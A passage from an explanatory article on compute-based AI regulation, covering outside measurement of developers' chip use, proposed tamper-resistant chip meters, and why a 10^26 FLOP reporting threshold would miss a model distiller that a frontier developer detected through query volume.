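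Outsiders have less information when a developer owns its chips. They can measure electricity use, but Ansari found no published estimate of how often power data would raise false alarms. The outside audits in Illinois may eventually let auditors inspect some of a developer's own logs, although the audits are meant to check compliance with safety duties, not to count operations.

Chips could in principle count their own operations. The H100 already has counters for this, but they are meant to help engineers find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's basic software might alter the results. Tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, by an estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to spread widely enough. If chip makers started now, regulators could begin relying on the meters between 2032 and 2034.

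A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss the distiller even if compute were measured perfectly, because its run took about 3.5 million H100-hours, a twentieth of what a run of 10^26 FLOP needs. A law that made cloud companies report every customer using that much compute would produce many reports about harmless work. Identity checks could help, since they need not depend on a threshold. The developer of the stronger model is better placed than a cloud company to notice distillation, because the distiller has to send the model a very large number of questions. Anthropic says it found the accounts of three Chinese developers this way, without knowing anything about their chips.
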